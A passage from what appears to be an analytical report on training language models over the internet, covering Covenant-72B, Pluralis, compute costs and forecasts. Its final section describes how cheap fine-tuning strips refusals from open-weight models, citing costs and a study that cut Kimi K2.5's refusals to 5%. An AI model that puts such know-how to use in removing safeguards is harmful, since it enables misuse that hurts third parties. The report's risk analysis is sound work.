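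Anyone with suitable hardware could join as a peer without approval and earn rewards through a blockchain, so the work had to be checked. A program called Gauntlet tested whether each update in a sample improved the model. It marked a peer down if its update helped more on random data than on the data assigned to that peer, which suggests copying. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted, with a limit of 20 accepted per round. At least 70 different peers contributed at some point.

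Peers in the Covenant-72B run had 20 minutes to compute in each round, and communication took another 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The earlier INTELLECT-1 run, which used DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers, trained a much smaller model of 10 billion parameters. Each of its rounds took 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of communication, so its chips were busy 82% of the time. At about 21 minutes per round, Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds would take about three months. Fewer peers took part than planned, so the team extended the training schedule, and it later reduced the size of the outer updates when progress stalled.

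Lidin and colleagues tested the finished model on seven standard multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained over the internet and models trained in ordinary clusters.

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
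|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72B | 1.1T | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 44.0 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10B | 1T | 32.7 | 44.8 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 77.4 | 43.8 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40B | 1.2T | 24.2 | 31.1 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 35.2 |
| LLM360 K2 | Cluster | 65B | 1.4T | 65.5 | 53.8 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 48.0 |
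| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70B | 2T | 65.6 | 57.4 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 7B | 2T | 41.7 | 45.1 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 78.7 | 44.2 |

Covenant-72B is clearly better than the other two internet-trained models. It beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, on two. It used about 12% less computing than K2 and a little over half as much as LLaMA-2-70B, based on a rough measure that multiplies parameters by tokens.

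Lidin and colleagues warn that these comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differ in their data, tokenisers, training recipes and number of tokens. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below both large cluster-trained models, before a short final phase of training on selected data, about a quarter of it instructions. That phase used little more than 1% of the tokens and raised the score to 67.1, so the lead on MMLU probably owes more to the choice of data than to SparseLoCo. Test settings also matter. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) gives INTELLECT-1 a score of 37.5 on MMLU, not 32.7.

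A proper test would train the same 72-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once over the internet and once in a cluster. Sarfi and colleagues consider that too expensive. In their largest controlled comparison, which used 2 billion parameters and 16 workers, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.34 for ordinary training. The Covenant-72B results make it unlikely that training over the internet with about 20 replicas makes a model much worse, but they can't rule out a moderate effect.

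### The communication time does not add up

The figure of 70 seconds is hard to square with the stated speed limits, which are 110 megabits per second for each node's uploads and 500 for its downloads. The size of an update follows from the compression settings:

1. The model's 72.7 billion parameters fill about 17.8 million blocks of 4,096.
2. A peer sends 64 values from each block, at 12 bits for the position and 2 for the value, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits.
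3. The whole update is therefore 15.9 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes.
4. At 110 megabits per second, sending it takes 145 seconds, about twice the reported time for the entire exchange.

Downloading widens the gap. In a round with 20 contributors, each peer has to download the other 19 updates, about 38 gigabytes in all, which takes 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second.

The SparseLoCo paper does not explain the discrepancy. It reports the same 70 seconds, measured in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the same limits for one "test node". Better compression of the positions would not account for the difference, because even at the theoretical minimum the upload would take 97 seconds. The numbers would roughly fit if the limits applied separately to each of a server's eight GPUs, but neither paper says they do.

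The discrepancy affects the method's efficiency, but not whether it works. The next table shows how each round would go if a peer sent its own 2-gigabyte update and then fetched 19 others, with 20 minutes of computing between exchanges. Sarfi and colleagues describe about 300 megabits per second as common for machines rented on Vast.ai. The last row is the office line from the first section.

| Connection speed | Sending one update | Fetching 19 updates | Share of time spent computing |
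|---|---|---|---|
| 110 Mb/s up, 500 Mb/s down | 145 seconds | 605 seconds | 62% |
| 300 Mb/s each way | 53 seconds | 1,008 seconds | 53% |
| 10,000 Mb/s each way | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 97% |

Even on the slowest of these connections, the chips would be working more than half the time. Someone who rented servers in well-connected data centres would lose almost no time to waiting.

This design would not extend to thousands of peers, because each one downloads every other peer's update. With 10,000 peers, that would be about 20 terabytes per round, which would take more than four hours on a 10-gigabit line. A larger run would have to combine the updates before they reached each machine, so that it downloaded only their sum. At 16 bits per parameter, the sum for a model of this size would take about two minutes to download on the same line, which is slower than in the Covenant-72B arrangement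 but workable.

Epoch AI also expects bandwidth to allow larger models. In December 2025 it estimated that INTELLECT-1's methods could support a model eight times larger if the machines sent a quarter as many numbers, each in 4 bits instead of 8. Covenant-72B, which is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, has since roughly confirmed this estimate. Epoch AI thought streaming could double the size again, but cautioned that developers had not tested many of these techniques at scale or together, and that some would fail.

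### What it costs to add replicas

Waiting time is easier to deal with than the loss in model quality. A given amount of computing produces a worse model as the number of replicas rises, because each replica sees a smaller share of the data and its weights drift away from the others' for most of each round. Averaging the separate updates of 100 replicas improves the model less than using the same computing for one long run in which every step builds on the last.

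In the DiLoCo experiments, perplexity did not get much worse with up to 64 replicas, but each added replica brought its own data and computing. Going from 8 replicas to 64 multiplied the computing by eight and only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96, so nearly all of the extra computing was wasted.

Charles and colleagues made a fairer comparison by dividing a fixed amount of data among one, two, four or eight replicas, with 30 local steps per round. The table shows the change in loss relative to ordinary data-parallel training.

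| Model size | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

With one or two replicas, DiLoCo can be better than ordinary training, because the outer update helps by itself. More replicas make it worse, though less so in larger models.

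Differences of 1% or 2% sound trivial, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that they correspond to a lot of computing. Charles and colleagues summarise their results in a formula, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one replica to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or 1.024. To cancel that out, the model would have to be 8^(0.0116/0.0985), or 1.28, times as large. These experiments used 20 tokens per parameter, so the training data grows in proportion to the model's size, and the computing grows with the square of its size. Matching the loss of a single replica therefore takes 1.28², or about 1.6, times the computing. Epoch AI puts the figure at 1.5, based on the same paper.

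Epoch AI then extends this to 10,000 nodes, with one replica each. Going from one replica to 10,000 takes about 4.43 eightfold increases, because 8^4.43 is about 10,000. If each eightfold increase multiplies the computing required by 1.5, the total is 1.5^4.43, or about six times the computing. Using 1.6 instead of 1.5 gives about eight times.

This is a very long extrapolation. Ten thousand replicas is 1,250 times the largest number that Charles and colleagues tested, and for models above 2.4 billion parameters they stopped at four. The true penalty could be smaller, because it shrank steadily with model size in the small models, and a frontier model would be hundreds of times larger than any of these. But the penalty may not keep shrinking. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted separately for each number of replicas imply that four replicas should overtake ordinary training at a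 few billion parameters, yet they were still 0.3% behind in the 10-billion-parameter test.

The penalty could also be much larger than sixfold. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 32 replicas. Each doubling of the number of replicas raised DiLoCo's loss by about 1% with 15 local steps per round and by about 2% with 50, compared with only 0.8% in the formula of Charles and colleagues. If these faster rates continued to 10,000 replicas, the same conversion would give penalties of roughly 20-fold and nearly 300-fold. SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo at each number of replicas, but its loss rose too. Such a small model probably exaggerates the problem, so the 300-fold figure is not a forecast, but the sixfold estimate is also uncertain and seems optimistic.

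A customer can reduce the penalty by renting capacity in fewer, larger lots. Ten thousand eight-GPU servers contain 80,000 GPUs. If the customer could rent these in lots of 300 with fast links inside each lot, there would be only 267 replicas, and by Epoch AI's rule the penalty would be about three instead of six. But 267 replicas is still 33 times as many as Charles and colleagues tested.

### When the model does not fit on one node

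Every method described so far requires each worker to hold the whole model, which gets harder as models grow. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. By this rule, Covenant-72B would need about 1.2 terabytes, and a server with eight B200s has about 1.4. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, or a dozen such servers for each replica. Someone who can rent a dozen servers in one place can link them normally, but someone with only single servers in different places, or home graphics cards, has to split the model across the internet.

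Pipeline parallelism splits a model across machines by giving each one a few layers. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin of Pluralis Research, shows why this is difficult over slow connections. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. For a text of 4,096 tokens, at 4 bytes per number, each machine must send 67 megabytes to the next. That takes about 5 seconds on a 100-megabit-per-second line. Getting through 32 stages in one direction therefore takes nearly three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes.

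A machine cannot start its layers until the previous machine's results arrive, so local steps don't help here. It does help to keep many batches moving through the pipeline at once and to have several machines for each stage. SWARM, a method from 2023, works this way. Programs called trainers send each batch to whichever machine in the next stage is fast and available, and choose another if one drops out. SWARM also benefits from the effect Long pointed to, that wider layers require more computing relative to communication.

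Pluralis added a way of compressing the data that pass between stages. Snewin calls the design a Subspace Network, and Epoch AI calls it Protocol Models. It restricts the model from the start so that each layer's output always lies in a small shared subspace. A much shorter list can then describe the 4,096 numbers exactly, just as two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a flat sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. The next machine can rebuild the numbers without error, whereas the usual approach of rounding or dropping some of them introduces errors that can build up from layer to layer. The compression makes the messages up to 100 times smaller, which cuts the 5 seconds to as little as 0.05.

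The compression loses no information, but the restriction could make the model less capable. Snewin says that a restricted model with 8 billion parameters performs about as well as a standard one, and that outsiders have reproduced the result at 1 billion parameters. Snewin is describing its own technology, and these models are well below frontier size.

Pluralis also ran a public test in which people contributed more than 1,700 consumer GPUs to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Compression was only part of the difficulty, because machines in the same stage still had to average their gradients, and these exchanges often failed when somebody dropped out. In some rounds, machines averaged with only 10% of their peers. Because failures were so common, the team let training continue with slightly mismatched copies and averaged some of the parameters every five steps to keep them close. A customer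 renting reliable servers should have far fewer such failures, so this test probably understates what a single renter could do with the same method.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tolerates slow links better, because most of the machines only produce attempts at problems, and a program scores those attempts. Each attempt is text. A 10,000-token attempt takes up about 40 kilobytes, which a 60-megabit line can send in a few milliseconds.

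In the other direction, the machines have to download updates to the model, which are large. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. Downloading it takes more than two hours on the same home line and under ten minutes at a gigabit per second. Asynchronous reinforcement learning makes these delays tolerable by letting machines keep producing attempts with an old version of the model while the new one downloads. According to Epoch AI, the old version is often two to five updates behind.

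Producing attempts also takes more GPU time than learning from them. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip spends most of that time fetching parameters from memory. A large part of the work can therefore go to scattered machines, while a smaller group of machines does the training.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest published example. More than 800 nodes helped train a version of QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. The system discarded groups of attempts that all received the same score, since these show nothing about which approach is better. Each update therefore needed more attempts, and the machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as the machines doing the training. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setting to train INTELLECT-3, the larger successor.

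It is less clear that the training achieved much. Kryś and colleagues point to tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the scattered machines or more general problems with reinforcement learning caused this. INTELLECT-2 shows that hundreds of nodes with slow connections can generate attempts for a training run, but it is weak evidence that such a run produces a more capable model.

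## How much computing power a scattered run can gather

Slow connections do not rule out large training runs, so the size of a run depends mostly on how many GPUs someone can gather and keep working. Volunteers and crypto networks have gathered few GPUs so far. A customer with tens of millions of dollars could in principle rent many more, but would usually get a better model by renting GPUs in a single place.

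### The record so far

The table lists the main attempts since late 2024 to pre-train a language model over the internet. The FLOP column uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10B | 1T | 6×10²² | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9×10²³ | Machines of approved contributors |
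| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5B | 36.6B | 1.6×10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7B | 1.1T | 4.8×10²³ | About 17 servers with eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6B | 500B | 2.6×10²² | 330 contributed nodes, plus Pluralis's own |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100B | 1.1B | 6.6×10²⁰ | 48 single A100s |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13B | 62.4B | 4.9×10²¹ | Home GPUs and rented servers |

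Anyone can download INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B, and Lidin and colleagues tested all three. The figures in the other rows come from the developers' own accounts. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the company's three runs, and Cruz's *Orion-100B*, published by the start-up Macrocosmos, gives the figures for Orion-100B.

Covenant-72B has used more computing power than any other scattered run. It used eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024.

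The largest documented run over the internet gathered no more computing power than one fairly large lot. It used seventeen servers with eight B200s each, which together have about the same peak speed as 300 H100s. The servers ran for about three months, which would cost roughly $1.9 million at Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per server. A customer who rented 300 H100s in one place and ran them at 40% of peak speed could do the same amount of computing in seven weeks.

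The number of participants is a poor guide to computing power. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days "alongside a small set of operator nodes". In one snapshot of the run's dashboard, Pluralis put the total at 28,420 trillion operations per second, about the peak speed of 29 H100s, and attributed 92% of it to its own operator nodes. At that moment, the contributors together were supplying the equivalent of two or three H100s.

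Avraham and colleagues also report that the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an ordinary H100 server. At the speed Pluralis gives for that server, one server with eight GPUs could have processed the same 500 billion tokens in about three and a half months.

Orion-100B involved much less training, but it is the closest published test of what a single renter could do. Cruz's team rented 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from several providers in five US data centres. The team spread each of three copies of the model over 16 GPUs, with no two neighbouring parts in the same place. The system trained at about 65% of the speed Cruz would expect from GPUs with fast links.

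The team stopped after about two days because of the cost. By then the model had been trained on 1.1 billion tokens, whereas a model of that size would normally need about 2 trillion. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, reaching 2 trillion would take seven years. Orion-100B shows that one customer can get a run working across several providers, but the run was too short to give much evidence of how good the finished model would be.

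Some companies claim larger models. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, over connections of one gigabit per second, and promised to publish the weights after retraining it. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration of training a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes. Neither source gives the number of training tokens, and the parameter count alone doesn't show how much computing a run used. Orion-100B, for example, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but took about 1/700 as much computing to train.

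### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a token called TAO for computing work. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each with its own task and owner. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after announcing the model.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) covers the dispute. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that is supposed to have nobody in charge. Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own community channels and sold tokens to pressure the team. Steeves's public response did not address these accusations. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours, which also reduced the value of contributors' earnings.

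The computers and the software remained available after the split. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reports that other participants restarted Covenant's three subnets from public code. Within four days, Steeves had set up a new training scheme called Teutonic on the subnet that had produced Covenant-72B. But training restarted with a model of only 0.9 billion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*.

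Steeves promised that Teutonic would train a model with a trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would happen in mid-to-late May. That was never very plausible. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, using every parameter for each token, would take 1.2×10²⁶ operations. This is 250 times the computing used to train Covenant-72B, and would take over 60 years at that run's pace.

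The run almost certainly did not happen. In May, the subnet's next step was a 24-billion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the model the subnet finished, which had only 8.6 billion parameters and came out of a competition between 2 June and 10 August. In late August, the 110-billion-parameter successor that Teutonic had posted still had random weights, so its training had not begun.

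In Teutonic's competition, each contestant took the current best model, trained it further on their own hardware and submitted the result as a challenge. If the new model predicted text measurably better, it replaced the current best. Slow connections were hardly a problem, because contestants exchanged only finished versions of the model. But their computing power did not add together. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, so most of the work behind the others was wasted, and each improvement had to be one that a single contestant could make alone.

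Dendrite Holdings reports that Teutonic-I scored 75.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B. That would be impressive for a model with an eighth as many parameters. But nobody has independently reproduced the score, and Dendrite Holdings does not identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for test questions. It also does not report the total computing used, so Teutonic-I is missing from the table.

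The split suggests that a skilled team may be harder to replace than GPUs. Within days, Bittensor had people willing to supply hardware, but half a year later it had not published another run as large as Covenant-72B.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training runs were roughly 1,000 times larger but were growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, or mid-2031.

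Epoch AI considers scattered frontier-scale runs technically feasible because it expects low-communication methods to keep improving. It also thinks good engineering can deal with unreliable machines, and the Pluralis-8B run supports this. Machines left that run 607 times in 40 days, or once every 95 minutes. Data centres have breakdowns too. Avraham and colleagues point out that Meta's 16,384-GPU run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. But Meta could replace a broken GPU with an identical one, while Pluralis had to use whatever machines joined.

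Avraham and colleagues tested how well training tolerates this disorder, using a model with a billion parameters. Training still worked when some machines were ten times faster than others. It got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging the model, but recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines.

Epoch AI is much less sure that anyone can gather enough GPUs. It considered three precedents or sources of supply.

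Folding@home, the volunteer project for simulating proteins, reached 2.43×10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network that sustained this for 100 days could perform about 2×10²⁵ operations, similar to the training of GPT-4 or Llama 3. About 6,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do the same work in the same time. Going by the 280,000 GPUs that Kryś and colleagues cite, each one contributed on average less than a hundredth of an H100's peak speed. Home graphics cards are faster now, but a very large number of volunteers may still provide only as much computing power as one medium-sized cluster.

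Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3×10²⁷ operations, six times as many as Grok 4 used. Bitcoin's machines could not train such a model, so the comparison only shows how much investment a payment scheme can attract. To attract as much, an AI network would have to convince people to expect similar returns, and the fall in TAO's price after one dispute suggests how easily they might lose confidence.

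The remaining source is spare capacity in existing AI chips. Epoch AI thinks many of these chips could be idle for long periods, but that a decentralised project could reach only a fraction of them.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that networks for training models over the internet could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. If training runs also lasted longer, these networks could train models using 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as the largest internet-trained models of 2025. Rapid growth could then continue for another three to six years. Even so, Epoch AI does not expect internet training to catch up with frontier training this decade.

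The speed this forecast gives for Covenant AI's network looks too high. Epoch AI puts it at an effective 9×10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre at the time. But a run of 4.8×10²³ operations over three months averages only about 6×10¹⁶ per second, which is nearly 5,000 times less than the data centre. Epoch AI also says networks would have to grow about 30-fold to match folding@home, which fits the lower figure. The higher figure is close to the peak 8-bit speed of 200 B200s, so it may be a theoretical maximum rather than the speed the network achieved.

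### Whether the 2026 runs fit the forecast

Growth in 2026 has been much slower than 20-fold a year. The record rose eightfold in the 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. The frontier is growing at least that fast, so the gap would never close at this rate. Nobody has documented a larger run since Covenant-72B, and counting those months lowers the rate to about threefold a year.

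The shortfall looks similar when measured from the date of the forecast. Between late December 2025 and early October 2026, the record less than doubled, from 2.9×10²³ operations for Consilience 40B to 4.8×10²³ for Covenant-72B. Growth of 20-fold a year would have multiplied it by about ten.

These rates depend on very few runs, and one large run could restore the old trend. Pluralis also increased its computing 16-fold in eight months, from Node0-7.5B to Pluralis-8B. But Pluralis-8B was still smaller than INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis-13B, which the company describes as a systems test, used less computing than Pluralis-8B. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training will not catch up this decade, and suggests that the 20-fold growth behind its projection was too optimistic.

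### What one customer could rent

A customer who pays for GPUs does not have to wait for a network to grow, and chips are plentiful. Epoch AI estimated the world total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Running as many operations within 100 days as Grok 4's training used would take about 146,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, less than 1% of that total.

Far fewer chips are available in small lots, though nobody has a good count. Individual marketplaces seem to hold only a tiny share of the world's chips. BlockEden.xyz repeats a claim that Gensyn's network had the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s when it launched in April 2026, which would be about 0.03% of the world total.

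Idle GPUs have probably become scarcer as well. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40% and that customers were rushing to secure GPUs from both the giant clouds and the neoclouds. Owners can easily rent out spare GPUs in such a market, which would leave fewer GPUs for volunteer projects. A large new customer would also push prices up further.

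By late 2026, most offers of a single H100 cost between $2 and $7 an hour, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). Narahari cites a market median of about $3.39, while Akash, the marketplace that published the comparison, charged $2.73. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives a price of $5.97 for Amazon H100s reserved and paid for in advance. The cheapest offer it lists was $1.49, on Vast.ai.

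Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days and runs them at 40% of peak speed:

1. Each H100 can perform about 9.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% it performs about 4×10¹⁴.
2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so 10,000 GPUs perform about 3.4×10²⁵ operations.
3. The customer pays for 10,000 × 100 × 24 = 24 million GPU-hours.
4. At $3.39 an hour, the bill is about $81 million.

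This is somewhat more computing than Epoch AI associates with GPT-4 and Llama 3, but it assumes all the GPUs are in one cluster. Splitting them into groups of 300 would mean training about 33 copies of the model. By Epoch AI's rule for the efficiency loss, matching the cluster's result would then take about twice as much computing. With 1,250 separate eight-GPU servers, it would take about four times as much. Sarfi and colleagues measured faster losses in a small model, with 15 local steps per round. At that rate, the eight-GPU servers would need about ten times as much computing as the cluster.

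The next table shows what it would cost to match the cluster run by keeping the same 10,000 GPUs for longer. It leaves out storage, staff, failed runs and time spent waiting for data.

| Price per H100-hour | One cluster, 100 days | Twice the computing, 200 days | Four times, 400 days | Ten times, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.73 | $66 million | $131 million | $262 million | $655 million |
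| $3.39 | $81 million | $163 million | $325 million | $814 million |
| $5.97 | $143 million | $287 million | $573 million | $1.4 billion |

A customer who stopped after 100 days would get the equivalent of 3.4×10²⁴ to 1.7×10²⁵ operations in a cluster. That is 30 to 150 times less computing than was used to train Grok 4, but at least seven times as much as was used for Covenant-72B. So a rich company or a government could already pay for a much larger scattered run than any that volunteers have managed.

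Matching Grok 4 would be far more expensive. In one cluster, it would take about 350 million GPU-hours, or $1.2 billion at the median price. Scattering 146,000 GPUs would create many more copies of the model, so the penalty under Epoch AI's rule would be a factor of three to seven. The customer would pay roughly $4 billion to $8 billion and wait one to two years, while the frontier moved further ahead.

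### Why a developer would normally choose one cluster

A developer with $81 million has no need to collect GPUs from hundreds of places. CoreWeave's data centre in Denton alone holds the equivalent of 130,000 H100s, 13 times as many as the example run uses. Scattered GPUs make financial sense only if they are cheap enough to make up for the lost efficiency. The $1.49 offer on Vast.ai is less than half the median price, so it would just about make up for a twofold loss, but a customer is unlikely to find 10,000 GPUs at the lowest advertised price.

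Cruz argues that scattered training can be cheaper. The 16 A100s that hold one copy of Orion-100B cost about $20 an hour, while one of the servers used for Covenant-72B costs about $50. Taking part is therefore cheaper with the A100s, but the server's eight B200s have about 3.6 times their combined peak speed, so each operation costs less on the B200s.

Cruz expects larger savings from interruptible rentals, in which providers offer GPUs at discounts of up to 90% but can take them back at short notice. A 90% discount would offset even a tenfold penalty. It is doubtful that anyone could get thousands of GPUs on those terms for months when demand is high, and Orion-100B did not use interruptible rentals.

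Prime Intellect returned to a centralised setting for INTELLECT-3, even though it had already built the software for training over the internet. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralised runs of reinforcement learning. But the return to a centralised setting may equally show that a company that knows how to train over the internet still prefers a cluster for its most ambitious work.

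A single renter would not have to keep the price of a token high, and nobody could leave as Covenant AI did. But the renter would still have to arrange hundreds of rentals, deal with machines that fail and pay for the lost efficiency. This is worth doing mainly for someone who cannot get a cluster, perhaps because of export controls, or who does not want any provider to see the whole run. In the $81 million example, the extra cost at the median price would be about $80 million to $730 million.

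Few people who want to train a model in secret could afford that, and a government that could might prefer to build its own cluster. Smaller runs don't need to be scattered. A single lot of 300 H100s costs about $2.4 million for 100 days and can perform 10²⁴ operations in that time, twice as many as the largest documented training run over the internet used.

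## What a few GPUs can change in an open-weight model

A set of 300 H100s would need weeks to match the largest pre-training run done over the internet, but it has far more computing power than most fine-tuning jobs can use. Someone who downloads a finished model can weaken its refusals, so that it answers requests its developer trained it to turn down, or try to teach it a dangerous skill it lacks. A few GPUs are clearly enough to weaken refusals. There is less evidence about teaching dangerous skills, and it suggests that people run short of other things before they run short of GPUs.

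### Why fine-tuning needs so little hardware

Fine-tuning takes little compute mainly because it uses little text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. They later fine-tuned it on 305 million tokens to test how well it resisted tampering. That is about 1,800 times fewer tokens, and the number of operations falls by the same factor.

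Memory is a separate problem, because ordinary fine-tuning still adjusts every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost by freezing the original parameters and training a small correction to them. A layer of the model multiplies its input, a list of numbers a, by a large table of weights W₀. LoRA adds a second term, made from two thin tables A and B, so that the layer's output h becomes:

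h = W₀a + BAa

If W₀ has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r × (n_in + n_out) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer.

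This lets the correction shift the layer's output in only r independent directions, which does little harm for many purposes. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, found that it matched or beat full fine-tuning on four language models, including GPT-3.

LoRA saves memory on the parameters it freezes. Training normally needs 16 bytes per parameter, but a frozen parameter needs only the two bytes that hold the parameter itself. LoRA saves a smaller share of the operations. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and for frozen parameters LoRA skips only the two that calculate how to change the parameter.

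The table applies these rules to the model of O'Brien and colleagues, assuming the trained correction has 1/256 as many parameters as the model. It leaves out the memory for intermediate results, which depends on how much text the GPUs process at once.

| | Pre-training | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 550 billion | 305 million | 305 million |
| Parameters adjusted | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 27 million |
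| Total FLOP | 2.3×10²² | 1.3×10¹⁹ | 8.4×10¹⁸ |
| Memory for one copy | 110 gigabytes | 110 gigabytes | 14 gigabytes |
| H100-hours at 40% of peak speed | 16,000 | 9 | 6 |

Small jobs rarely run so efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues used full fine-tuning for half of their runs and low-rank fine-tuning for the other half. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory. That is 34 GPU-hours, or about $115 at the median H100 price of $3.39 per hour. H200s cost more to rent, but even at twice the price a run would cost about $230. The low-rank runs would fit on a good home graphics card.

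Larger models need more GPUs than this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 70 H100s, so even low-rank fine-tuning would take at least nine eight-GPU servers with fast links between them. Storing the frozen weights at lower precision would reduce that number. Full fine-tuning would take about 560 H100s. So "a few GPUs" may mean one card for a small model and a hundred or so for the largest, and a customer can still rent that many as a single small lot.

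### Weakening refusals

A little more training can remove a model's refusals because developers add them late in training, on top of knowledge the model already has. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describe the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact.

Researchers have known this since at least 2023, when Lermen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues published early demonstrations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that one of these early attacks cost less than $0.20 and needed only a handful of examples. The attack worked on Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights would not fix the underlying weakness. That is true, but a company that sells fine-tuning can at least inspect customers' jobs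 and close their accounts.

Newer models have not become much harder to alter. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports a study from April 2026 in which an expert spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours altering Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3. The model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests fell from 100% to 5%. At the median price, $500 buys about 150 H100-hours, or 15 GPUs for ten hours. The UK AI Security Institute also says people can remove open-weight models' safeguards quickly and cheaply.

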